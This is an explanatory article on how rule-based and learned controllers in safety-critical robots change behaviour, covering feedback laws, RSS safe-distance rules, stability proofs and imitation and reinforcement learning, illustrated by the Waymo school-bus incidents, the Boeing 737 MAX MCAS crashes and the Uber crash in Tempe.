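# Learned and rule-based control in safety-critical robots: how behaviour changes and how far it can be predicted

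## Robots, controllers and the ways their behaviour can change

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves in response. Its controller is the part of the software that turns sensor readings into movements. Engineers wrote the controllers of the first industrial robots by hand, as equations, thresholds and if-then logic, and such rule-based control is still common in industry. Many newer robots get part of their behaviour from a neural network trained on large collections of recorded examples or by trial and error in simulation. Driverless cars and humanoid robots generally combine the two approaches.

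Hand-written and learned software change in different ways, and engineers have different methods for predicting what a robot running each will do. These differences matter most where robots work among people.

### Sensing, deciding and acting

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a university textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), divides the work of an autonomous robot into three stages: See, Think and Act. A driverless car goes through all three when it approaches a school bus that has stopped to let children off. The bus's red lights are flashing, and a hinged sign called a stop arm sticks out from its left side. US drivers generally have to stop for a bus in this state and stay stopped.

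The cars in this example belong to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, and carry three main types of sensor. Waymo explains in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that lidar (which times reflected laser pulses) captures the shapes of objects in three dimensions, cameras pick up signs and the colours of lights, and radar tracks speed, even through heavy rain or fog. Waymo says the software uses these readings to locate the car on a detailed stored map, identify nearby objects, predict the paths each might take, and plan a trajectory (a path with speeds attached). Lower-level software then converts the trajectory into braking and steering. The car slows, the bus looks larger in the next camera image, and the cycle starts again with that image. The result of each decision therefore feeds into the next, which engineers call feedback, and a system that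 uses feedback is called "closed-loop".

In a real machine the stages run at the same time, at different rates. A typical four-rotor drone, according to Gammelli and colleagues, processes camera images about 30 times a second, updates its map twice a second, plans a trajectory ten times a second and corrects its flight 200 times a second. Each component uses the latest output available from the others. A car built this way may therefore be braking according to a plan based on a slightly older picture of the bus.

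### Rules, policies and weights

A rule-based controller for the bus might contain a line such as "if a school bus is within 40 metres and its red lights are flashing, set the target speed to zero". Beneath it would sit an equation for the braking itself. Gammelli and colleagues describe a standard one:

$$u = -k_p\, e - k_d\, \frac{de}{dt}$$

Here $e$ is the car's distance from the intended stopping point, $de/dt$ is how fast that distance is changing, and $u$ is the acceleration the controller commands. Designers write all of the controller's code and choose all of its parameters, including the two gains, $k_p$ and $k_d$. A very large $k_p$ can make the motion oscillate, and a large $k_d$ damps the oscillation but may make the response sluggish.

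A policy is a function from what the robot observes to what it does. Strictly, the rule and the equation above already make up a policy, but roboticists mostly use the word for a function that a neural network has learned, and so do the pages that follow. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) sets out a simple version. The network takes a list of numbers $s$ that describes the situation and passes it through $k$ layers:

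$$h_0 = s, \qquad h_i = \text{relu}(W_i h_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad N(s) = W_k h_{k-1} + b_k$$

Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers $W_i$ and adds a list of numbers $b_i$. The function relu then replaces every negative result with zero. The last layer, which skips that step, produces one score for each possible action, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. The weights are all the numbers in the $W_i$ and $b_i$.

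Suppose the car had only two actions, "wait" and "proceed", and their scores at the bus were 4.1 and 3.9. The car would wait, but a small change in the input or the weights could reverse the order and make it proceed. No weight is labelled as being about buses, so an engineer cannot look up the relevant line as in the rule-based version. The networks in cars and humanoids are far larger and usually output movements or trajectories instead of choosing between two actions, but they use the same kind of arithmetic.

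Training is the search for good weights, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces an error or increases a reward. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, developers collect recordings of an expert doing the task, choose a network, define a measure of how far its actions differ from the expert's, and adjust the weights until the difference is small. For the bus, the recordings would show human drivers stopping and waiting. Inference means running the trained network on new sensor readings, which does not change the weights.

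A learned policy seldom drives a robot's motors directly. It usually sends commands to an underlying controller. *SPACE* (2026) describes this arrangement for robot arms, which often move less than commanded because the controller follows commands imperfectly. The robot's behaviour therefore depends on both the trained network and the hand-written control equations, and either can cause a failure.

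### What makes a setting safety-critical

The engineering association IEEE, in *Safety Critical*, calls a system safety-critical if its failure could directly cause death, serious injury, significant property damage or major environmental harm. NASA's definition for software, in the *SWE-205* page of its engineering handbook, is broader. It covers programs that contribute to a hazard or control a safety-critical function, and also programs that only detect and correct a dangerous state, including a monitor that goes years without needing to apply the brakes.

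A robot's surroundings affect how many surprises it meets and how much harm a bad movement can do. Gammelli and colleagues note that a factory engineers its welding robots and their workspace together, so that few surprises arise. If a robot arm behind a fence moves badly, it may damage only a car door. Nobody can engineer a public street this way. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off, according to a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

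### Four ways for behaviour to change

People say "the robot's behaviour changed" of quite different events. A compact way to separate them is to write the robot's action as

$$a = \pi(o, m; W)$$

where $o$ is what the sensors deliver now, $m$ is whatever the software has stored or estimated so far, and $W$ stands for the weights or, in a rule-based machine, for the gains and thresholds. The action can change because $o$ is new, because $m$ has changed, because people have installed a different $\pi$ or $W$, or because the machine has altered $W$ by itself.

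**A robot's behaviour can change when the same software meets a new situation.** NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened its investigation, describes an encounter in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of the bus, so the stop arm was on the far side. The car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away past the extended arm. NHTSA had not yet established the cause, and the angle may have had nothing to do with it. But an engineer who had watched the same version wait behind fifty buses would have learned little about how it would behave when approaching one from the side, even though the difference is small.

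Distribution shift is a gap between the situations in the training data and those met in use, and a robot can cause it by its own movements. If a car stops half a metre further forward than the human drivers did in its recordings, it sees the bus from a position the recordings don't cover, so its next output may be slightly worse, and the error grows. Gammelli and colleagues treat this compounding as one of the main obstacles to relying on cloned behaviour. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) calls the resulting loss of performance "Action Error" when a network trained offline starts to act inside the loop.

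**The software's memory or estimates change.** A truck passes between the car and the bus and hides the flashing lights for two seconds. If the software has stored the estimate "lights on", the car stays put. If the estimate fades too quickly, the car may set off, even though the bus and the weights have not changed. Waymo says in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that its software combines sensor readings over time.

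Information can also reach $m$ from outside. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, describes such a case. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car needed no new software to go from waiting to driving on. Predicting what such a machine will do therefore means considering what it has stored and what people have told it, as well as what is in front of it.

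On-board adaptation can involve a good deal of computation. *PredVLA* (2026) describes a robot-arm policy whose weights stay fixed in use. At every control step, the software revises a set of internal variables to fit the most recent observations better. It uses gradients to do this, much as training does, but doesn't change the weights. This kind of adaptation is easy to mistake for on-board learning because the two can share the same mathematics.

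**Behaviour can change when people install a new version.** Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA in December 2025, attributes many of its cars' school-bus violations to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The software already had features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how it predicted what other road users intend. With the new predictions, it sometimes computed that a car waiting at a school bus was in the way, and the car moved off to clear the path. Earlier versions had not done this. An error that a new version makes in something older versions did correctly is called a regression.

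Waymo does not say in the filing whether the new prediction method was trained or written by hand, and a hand-written one could have produced the same fault. The fault came from the interaction of two parts, each with a sensible purpose. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles. By then it knew of no collisions from the fault, though police had issued citations. The correction may not have been enough. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had come after the correction.

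**The weights change during use.** If the car drives past a bus and a remote operator marks this as a mistake, the car's own computer runs a step of gradient descent and stores the new weights. The car may then wait at the next bus, but it may also behave differently at a level crossing, because the same weights are used in both situations. Its weights now differ from those of every other car in the fleet, and nobody has tested them.

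That is on-board learning. Waymo describes a different arrangement, known as fleet learning, in which it trains its networks away from the cars, partly on data the cars collect, and sends out a new version only after a safety review. Humanoid developers also typically train policies offline and then freeze them, according to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey by Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) of robots that improve after delivery. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, draws the same contrast between "learned" and "learning" AI in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*.

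Everyday usage and some research blur these distinctions. Nguyen and colleagues use "self-evolution" only for lasting changes, but those changes can be in a library of stored skills or a planning procedure as well as in the weights. When a humanoid is said to "keep learning" in its owner's house, it is therefore unclear what is changing.

Very little of this depends on neural networks. A purely rule-based car can meet a bus at an angle its engineers never considered. Its estimates and maps change as it drives, and its engineers send it new versions that contain new mistakes. It can even do something similar to on-board learning if its engineers let it tune its own parameters. For example, it might measure how strongly the brakes respond, which varies with load and wear, and recalculate $k_p$ and $k_d$ while the car is moving. These parameters then change in use, just as weights would. But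 there are only a few of them, each has a physical meaning, and the engineers who wrote the tuning formula can also set limits on its results. A training step in a large network may alter millions of weights at once and affect behaviour in situations other than those that prompted it.

We need to know more about the robots that people now work and travel with than whether they "use AI" or "follow rules". We also need to know whether their learning takes place on board or centrally before each release, and how that affects our ability to predict what they will do, correct them and keep them within limits.

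## How a rule-based controller decides, and what can be proved about it

Engineers who write a controller by hand can follow every step from sensor reading to movement, so they can work out much of its behaviour on paper. Most such controllers combine a few simple components: feedback laws that set how hard to push or brake, state machines that track which stage of a task the robot has reached, and threshold rules that trigger an action when a value crosses a limit.

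### Feedback laws, state machines and thresholds

The braking equation in the previous section had two terms. A widely used feedback law adds a third, and engineers call it PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative:

$$u = -k_p\, e \;-\; k_i \int_0^t e\, d\tau \;-\; k_d\, \frac{de}{dt}$$

The error $e$ is negative while the car is short of the intended stopping point and positive once it has gone past. As before, the proportional term responds to the size of the error and the derivative term damps the motion.

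The integral term adds up the error over time, which helps when a steady force pushes the car off target. A downhill slope of 3 per cent, for example, pulls the car forward at about 0.3 m/s². If $k_p$ is 0.5 per second squared and there is no integral term, the car settles 0.6 metres past the point, where the proportional term cancels the slope's pull. With an integral term, the sum grows for as long as the error lasts, and the extra command brings the car back. The controller stores this sum, so its command depends on past errors as well as the current one. If an obstacle holds a robot arm away from its target for a minute, the sum can become very large, and the arm may lurch when the obstacle goes away. Engineers therefore usually cap the sum.

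A state machine is a list of the stages a robot can be in, with the conditions for moving from one to another. For the school bus, the stages might be Driving, Stopping and Waiting. The car goes from Driving to Stopping when the software detects a bus with flashing lights, from Stopping to Waiting when its speed reaches zero, and from Waiting back to Driving when the lights have been off for two seconds. The list is finite, so an engineer can check every transition and confirm that no route leads from Waiting to Driving without "lights off". But this check does not cover how the software decides that the lights are off. If the programmer defined "lights off" as "no flashing lights detected", the passing truck from the previous section would be enough to make the car drive off. Longer lists are also harder to check, because thirty yes/no conditions can combine in more than a billion ways.

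A threshold rule for braking needs a distance at which to start. If the car is travelling at speed $v$, takes $t$ seconds to react and then slows at a constant rate $a$, it stops after

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the car travels 10 metres during the delay and 33.3 metres while braking, so it needs 43.3 metres to stop. The example rule from the previous section set the target speed to zero only once a school bus was within 40 metres, which is too late at this speed. The car would reach the bus still moving at 6.3 m/s, about 23 km/h. The rule is adequate only up to about 19 m/s, a limit that can be calculated without a road test.

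The answer is only as accurate as the numbers used to calculate it, though. On a wet road that allows braking of 3 m/s², the car needs 76.7 metres.

### A rule for following another car

A car in traffic does not have to leave 43 metres behind every vehicle, because the vehicle in front also takes some distance to stop. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, extended the stopping-distance rule to this case. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and they called their set of rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For a rear car at speed $v_r$ and a front car at speed $v_f$, the minimum safe gap is

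$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\, a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

The rear car's response time is $\rho$. In the worst case, it accelerates at $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ during that time and then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. The front car brakes at no more than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance. The plus sign outside the bracket sets negative results to zero. If the front car is standing still and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula reduces to the stopping-distance rule.

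For example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one behind the other. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car needs 47 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the minimum gap is 22 metres.

Once the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has $\rho$ seconds to respond and must then brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the gap is too small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows these rules never hits the one in front. Every dangerous episode starts from a safe gap. During the episode, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula keeps it above zero at both moments. The episode therefore ends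 without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one.

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and a rear car braking at 6 m/s² hits it despite following the rule exactly. Assuming a higher value requires a longer gap. With an infinite value, the formula treats every car ahead as a stationary obstacle and the gap grows to 47 metres, which would prevent a normal flow of traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values, so the guarantee depends partly on numbers that people have to agree on.

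Rules can also conflict. In RSS, each nearby vehicle places an upper limit on a car's acceleration, and the car obeys the lowest one. These limits are compatible because they are all upper limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider adding a rule that a car should speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind. A car between two others might then have to brake for the one ahead and accelerate for the one behind. Engineers could no longer treat the cars in pairs and would need a different proof that considers all of them together.

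*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the RSS distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other. It treats the two cases separately, assuming that a car has to stop completely and change gear to switch between them. This is very likely true of an ordinary car, but it is another assumption about the machine that someone has to confirm outside the proof.

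### Proofs of stability and safety

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on combining machine learning with control theory, set out the standard methods of proof for controllers in general. Stability means that a robot which starts near its target stays near it. The classic way to prove this, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is to find a quantity $V$ that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the robot moves. It plays the part of energy. For the two-term braking equation with fixed positive gains, writing $v$ for $de/dt$, a suitable choice is

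$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}k_p e^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2, \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = k_p\,e\,v + v\,(-k_p e - k_d v) = -k_d v^2$$

The result is never positive, so $V$ cannot grow and a car that starts near the stopping point stays near it. $V$ stops falling only when the car is at rest. If the car is at rest anywhere else, the proportional term sets it moving again, so it must end up at the stopping point. This calculation covers every starting position and speed, whereas test drives can cover only some of them.

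This guarantee assumes that the car delivers the commanded acceleration exactly and immediately. Schoellig and colleagues describe a weaker guarantee for machines that don't. If the disturbances stay below a known bound, the robot ends up within a distance of the target that depends on that bound.

A stable controller can still be dangerous. If $k_p$ and $k_d$ are both 0.5, a car that starts at rest 10 metres short of the stopping point goes about 3 metres past it before coming back. The proof above covers this controller, but the car could still hit children crossing one metre beyond the point.

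To show that a robot is safe, engineers look for a set of collision-free states that it never leaves. Some collision-free states must be excluded because a collision is already unavoidable, as when a car is 20 metres from a wall, moving at 20 m/s, and can brake at only 6 m/s². Reachability analysis works backwards from collisions to find every such state. The remaining states are safe, provided the controller takes the right action at the edge of the set. For the car, the stopping-distance formula gives this edge, so the braking rule is a simple reachability result.

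Computers do the same for more complicated machines by laying a grid over all possible states, but Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. If each quantity is divided into 100 values, a machine described by position and speed needs 10,000 grid points. A drone needs about twelve quantities for its position, orientation and rates of movement, which gives $10^{24}$ points. Some methods need less computation, but they generally certify only part of the safe set. Engineers also place limits of this kind around learned controllers, which a later section covers.

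### Matching code to requirements

Neither kind of proof shows that the code on the robot matches the equations. To check that, engineers trace requirements. They give each requirement, such as "begin braking while the free distance still exceeds the stopping distance", an identifier and link it to the safety goal it serves, the code that implements it and the tests that run that code. This reveals any requirement that no code implements. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hardware faults and software bugs, includes this kind of traceability. But as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, a car can satisfy the standard and still crash because its logic was bad. Tracing the 40-metre bus rule, for example, would not reveal that the rule is a mistake.

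Written code also lets engineers find out what an edit affects. Suppose they lower the assumed braking from 6 to 5 m/s², which raises the stopping distance at 20 m/s from 43.3 to 50 metres. A program can list every function that reads this number, then every function that uses those functions' results, and so on. Engineers rerun the tests for everything on the list, but they don't need to retest code outside it, such as the code for the windscreen wipers.

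Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are much more pessimistic about changes to a car's planning software. They calculate that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that the chance of a fatal accident is below one in a billion per hour. If a single line of the planning code changes, the count has to start again, because the new line may have introduced a new failure. They object to using mileage as the main evidence for safety. A list of affected functions gives engineers better evidence, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A car that brakes earlier changes what it meets a few seconds later, including how the drivers behind it react, so code that nobody edited receives inputs it has never had before.

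### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to the ATSB, Australia's transport safety bureau, which helped analyse the flight recorders. The official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, describes the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the part of the flight control software that pushed the nose down.

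MCAS was a threshold rule. It activated when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were up, and the angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the aircraft) exceeded a limit that depended on speed. It then tilted the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to lower the nose. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with a switch on the control column. Using the switch also reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later if the angle still appeared too high.

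The software took the angle of attack from a single sensor. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read 21 degrees higher than the one on the other side of the aircraft, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. Once the pilots had retracted the flaps, the false reading satisfied the rule, and the software moved the stabiliser as its designers had specified. The pilots countered with the trim switch, which reset the rule, and the software then moved the stabiliser again. After the first officer took over the controls and trimmed too little, the force needed on the column rose to 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75.

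Several earlier decisions, each with a reason behind it, had made the repetition dangerous:

- Boeing assumed that pilots would use the switch to bring the aircraft completely back to neutral, so each new activation could safely start from there.
- Its engineers first limited each movement of the stabiliser to 0.6 degrees. Flight tests showed that MCAS needed more at low speeds, and they raised the limit to 2.5 degrees out of a possible 4.2. Two uncorrected activations could then push the stabiliser all the way.
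- Pulling back on the column normally interrupts a nose-down command. MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back, so the engineers disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active.

Boeing did not update all of its safety documents after raising the limit, a lapse that requirement tracing is meant to prevent. KNKT thinks the FAA's flight control specialists may therefore not have known of the change.

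Boeing rated an unintended activation as a "major" failure, so it did not have to do the more rigorous analyses required for "hazardous" ones. The rating depended on pilots responding correctly within three seconds. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column in under two seconds but did not use the trim switch until the stabiliser had been moving for ten seconds. On the aircraft's previous flight, with the same bad sensor, the crew switched off the electric trim after 12 activations in 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and landed safely. Boeing had records of 25 false stall warnings or similar activations in 17 years, mostly from failed angle sensors, across more than 240 million flight hours.

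The crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019 killed 157 people, according to Reuters' *U.S. safety experts dispute aspects of Ethiopia 737-MAX air crash findings* (2022). In their final report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the Ethiopian investigators again attribute the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false angle reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected that the report included too little on crew training and emergency procedures.

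*Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) matches each fault in MCAS's logic with a rewritten rule. MCAS now uses both sensors and acts only once for each high-angle event. It also stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. The changes can be described in a few sentences, but the FAA spent more than 18 months and 60,000 working hours checking them and everything connected with them. It lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020 (FAA, *737 MAX Timeline*, 2022).

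### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software computed. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph (about 20 m/s). With the delay and braking assumed earlier, the car needed 43 metres to stop.

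| Seconds before impact | Object class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
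| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

To predict where an object would go, the software combined the object's earlier positions with a typical goal for its class. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. This rule worked badly for the woman, who was walking across the road the whole time. Her class changed several times in four seconds, and each change discarded the positions that would have shown her movement. The rule may seem reasonable when an object's class is stable.

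The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second before it could brake, a delay Uber had added because false alarms might cause violent braking on an empty road. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

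Removing the delay would not have prevented the crash by itself. The software could increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s², but it had only 1.2 seconds. In that time it could have slowed the car by roughly 8 mph. The earlier four seconds, in which the software had detected the pedestrian but mispredicted her path, mattered more.

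The design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although people at Uber knew that this happened. Test operators told NTSB investigators that they routinely met such people, and the company used motorised dummies to train operators for them. Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator looking at her phone instead of the road, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors.

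After the crash, Uber's engineers changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, allow for pedestrians crossing mid-block, and brake without the delay. In a simulation of the crash, the new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence of improvement, since Uber ran the simulation itself and had written the changes with this crash in mind. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it had tested the new version only at speeds up to 25 mph.

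### What is predictable about a written rule

After both accidents, investigators could use the recorded inputs to identify the rule behind each output and say which change would have produced a different one. Engineers could have done the same beforehand for any input they thought to try. If they know the sensor readings, the stored values and the software version, they can work out what a written rule will do, often for a whole range of inputs at once, as with the stopping distance. Written rules differ from neural networks because people can read the rules' conditions and reason about them. Repeatability alone does not distinguish the two, since a network with frozen weights can also give the same output each time for the same input.

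No one can predict from the rules alone which inputs a controller will receive. The MCAS code could not have shown anyone that a repair shop would miscalibrate a sensor, or how a crew would react to several alarms at once. There is also no proof that a list of situations is complete. When a machine acts repeatedly on people who respond to it, its behaviour over a minute may be hard to predict even if each step is obvious. Predicting these things requires evidence from outside the code, such as sensor failure records, trials with ordinary pilots and observations of how people actually cross roads, and Boeing and Uber already had some of this evidence.

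## How behaviour is learned from data, and which parts of today's robots are learned

Uber's engineers had to decide in advance what their software would assume about pedestrians, and they left out people crossing away from a crosswalk. Developers who train a network don't write such assumptions down. They supply recordings of good driving, or a score that rises with better driving, and an optimisation program adjusts the network's weights to imitate the recordings or raise the score. A network trained on recordings without people crossing away from a crosswalk may still handle them no better than Uber's software did.

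### Learning from demonstrations

Behaviour cloning starts from demonstrations, which are pairs of an observation $o$ and the action $a$ that an expert took. For a car, the expert is a human driver. For a robot arm, it is usually a person guiding the arm by remote control. The network gives each possible action a probability, written $\pi(a \mid o)$, and the loss for one pair is

$$L(W) = -\log \pi(a \mid o; W)$$

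The loss is zero if the network gives the expert's action a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

In the school bus example, the network scored "wait" at 4.1 and "proceed" at 3.9. The usual way to turn scores into probabilities is to raise $e$ to the power of each score and divide by the total, which gives "wait" a probability of 0.55. If the human driver waited, the loss is $-\log 0.55$, or 0.60. Gradient descent then updates the weights:

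$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

The derivative measures how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. Developers choose the step size $\eta$. Suppose one step changes the scores to 4.55 and 3.45. The probability of "wait" then rises to 0.75, and the loss falls to 0.29. Training repeats this step over a very large number of pairs.

*End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, traces end-to-end driving back to ALVINN, a 1988 system in which a small network produced steering commands from a camera and a laser range finder. Many newer networks instead output waypoints, which are positions for the next few seconds, and a separate controller follows them. According to the survey, outputting control commands directly can make the motion jerky and tie the network to one vehicle's handling, but neither approach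 clearly performs better.

A low loss shows that the network's outputs match the expert's, but they may match for the wrong reasons. In recordings of traffic, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a tenth of a second later. A network can therefore achieve a low loss by repeating the previous action, but a car controlled by that network might stop at a red light and never set off again. Chen and colleagues call this causal confusion. In the 2026 talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, gives the further example of a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking.

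### Why small errors compound

A cloned policy's own errors can take it into situations that its recordings don't cover. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) calculates how much these errors can add to the total penalty on a task of $T$ steps, when the penalty at each step is at most 1 and the policy's action differs from the expert's in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations the expert encounters.

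Until its first mistake, the policy meets the same situations as the expert. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, the error rate at that step. Afterwards the car may be somewhere that no recording covers, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. Adding this up over all steps gives

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; \varepsilon T^2$$

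because the average of the $\varepsilon_t$ is $\varepsilon$.

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $T$ is 100, the policy makes one mistake per run on average in the expert's situations. If that mistake always comes at the first step, all 100 steps can go wrong, and the extra cost reaches the bound of 100. The first sum gives 50.5 if mistakes are equally likely at every step. A 100-step task can cost at most 100 anyway, so with these numbers the bound gives no guarantee for a policy that is 99 per cent accurate.

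*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a milder example, in which each prediction takes the previous one as its input. One mistake makes the following predictions wrong until another mistake cancels it. At the same error rate, the paper's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with one if the predictions were independent.

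They also prove a much smaller upper bound on the extra cost for a policy whose error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations that it reaches itself. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert takes over after step $t$ instead of step $t-1$, the policy chooses one more action, which is wrong with probability $\varepsilon_t$ and then adds at most $u$. Repeating this for all $T$ steps replaces the expert completely, so the extra cost is at most $u\varepsilon T$. If $u$ is 1, the bound in the example falls from 100 to 1.

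A driver can correct a drift of 20 centimetres within a second or two, so $u$ is small for that mistake. It is larger if the car has pulled out in front of a truck, because even an expert may then be unable to prevent a crash. In the worst case $u$ is as large as $T$, and the bound is again $\varepsilon T^2$.

Ross and colleagues propose a procedure called DAgger to get a low error rate from a policy in the situations it reaches itself. Developers train the policy on demonstrations, let it act, and record the situations it reaches. An expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken. The developers add these pairs to the dataset, retrain on everything and repeat. Letting an unfinished policy act on a public road would be dangerous, but simulation avoids the danger. Motional, a driverless car company, trains its planner over several consecutive simulated time steps so that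 it practises correcting its own errors. In *Transitioning from Rule-Based to ML-Powered Motion Planning* (2025), its engineer Alexander Hu reports that a simple version of this increased training computation more than tenfold, and that the company then reduced that computation by a factor of more than eight.

The quadratic bound is a worst case, and cloning often does better. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) considers an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation and a single network that makes the decisions at every step. If the network trains with the logarithmic loss above, the extra cost for a given number of demonstrations grows only in proportion to $T$. Longer demonstrations contain more information about the same weights, so $\varepsilon$ can be lower for longer tasks. The proof assumes that some choice of weights reproduces the expert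 exactly. When the expert's behaviour is partly random, as a human driver's is, quadratic growth can still occur unless mistakes are easy to recover from. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the clones worse.

Errors do compound in driving. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, trained a small network to predict where human drivers would go. In one simulated scene, the network was extrapolating its own errors half a second after taking control, and the car eventually left the road.

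### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. Developers write a reward function that scores each step, for example by adding points for progress and subtracting them for collisions, and training searches for weights that give a high total. In the widely used policy-gradient methods, the policy runs many times with some randomness in its actions. For each action $a_t$, the training software estimates the advantage $A_t$, which is positive if the rest of the run went better than usual and negative if it went worse. It then moves the weights in the direction

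$$\sum_t A_t\, \frac{\partial}{\partial W} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t; W)$$

The logarithm is the same as in behaviour cloning. Cloning makes every recorded action more likely, while reinforcement learning does this only for actions with a positive advantage.

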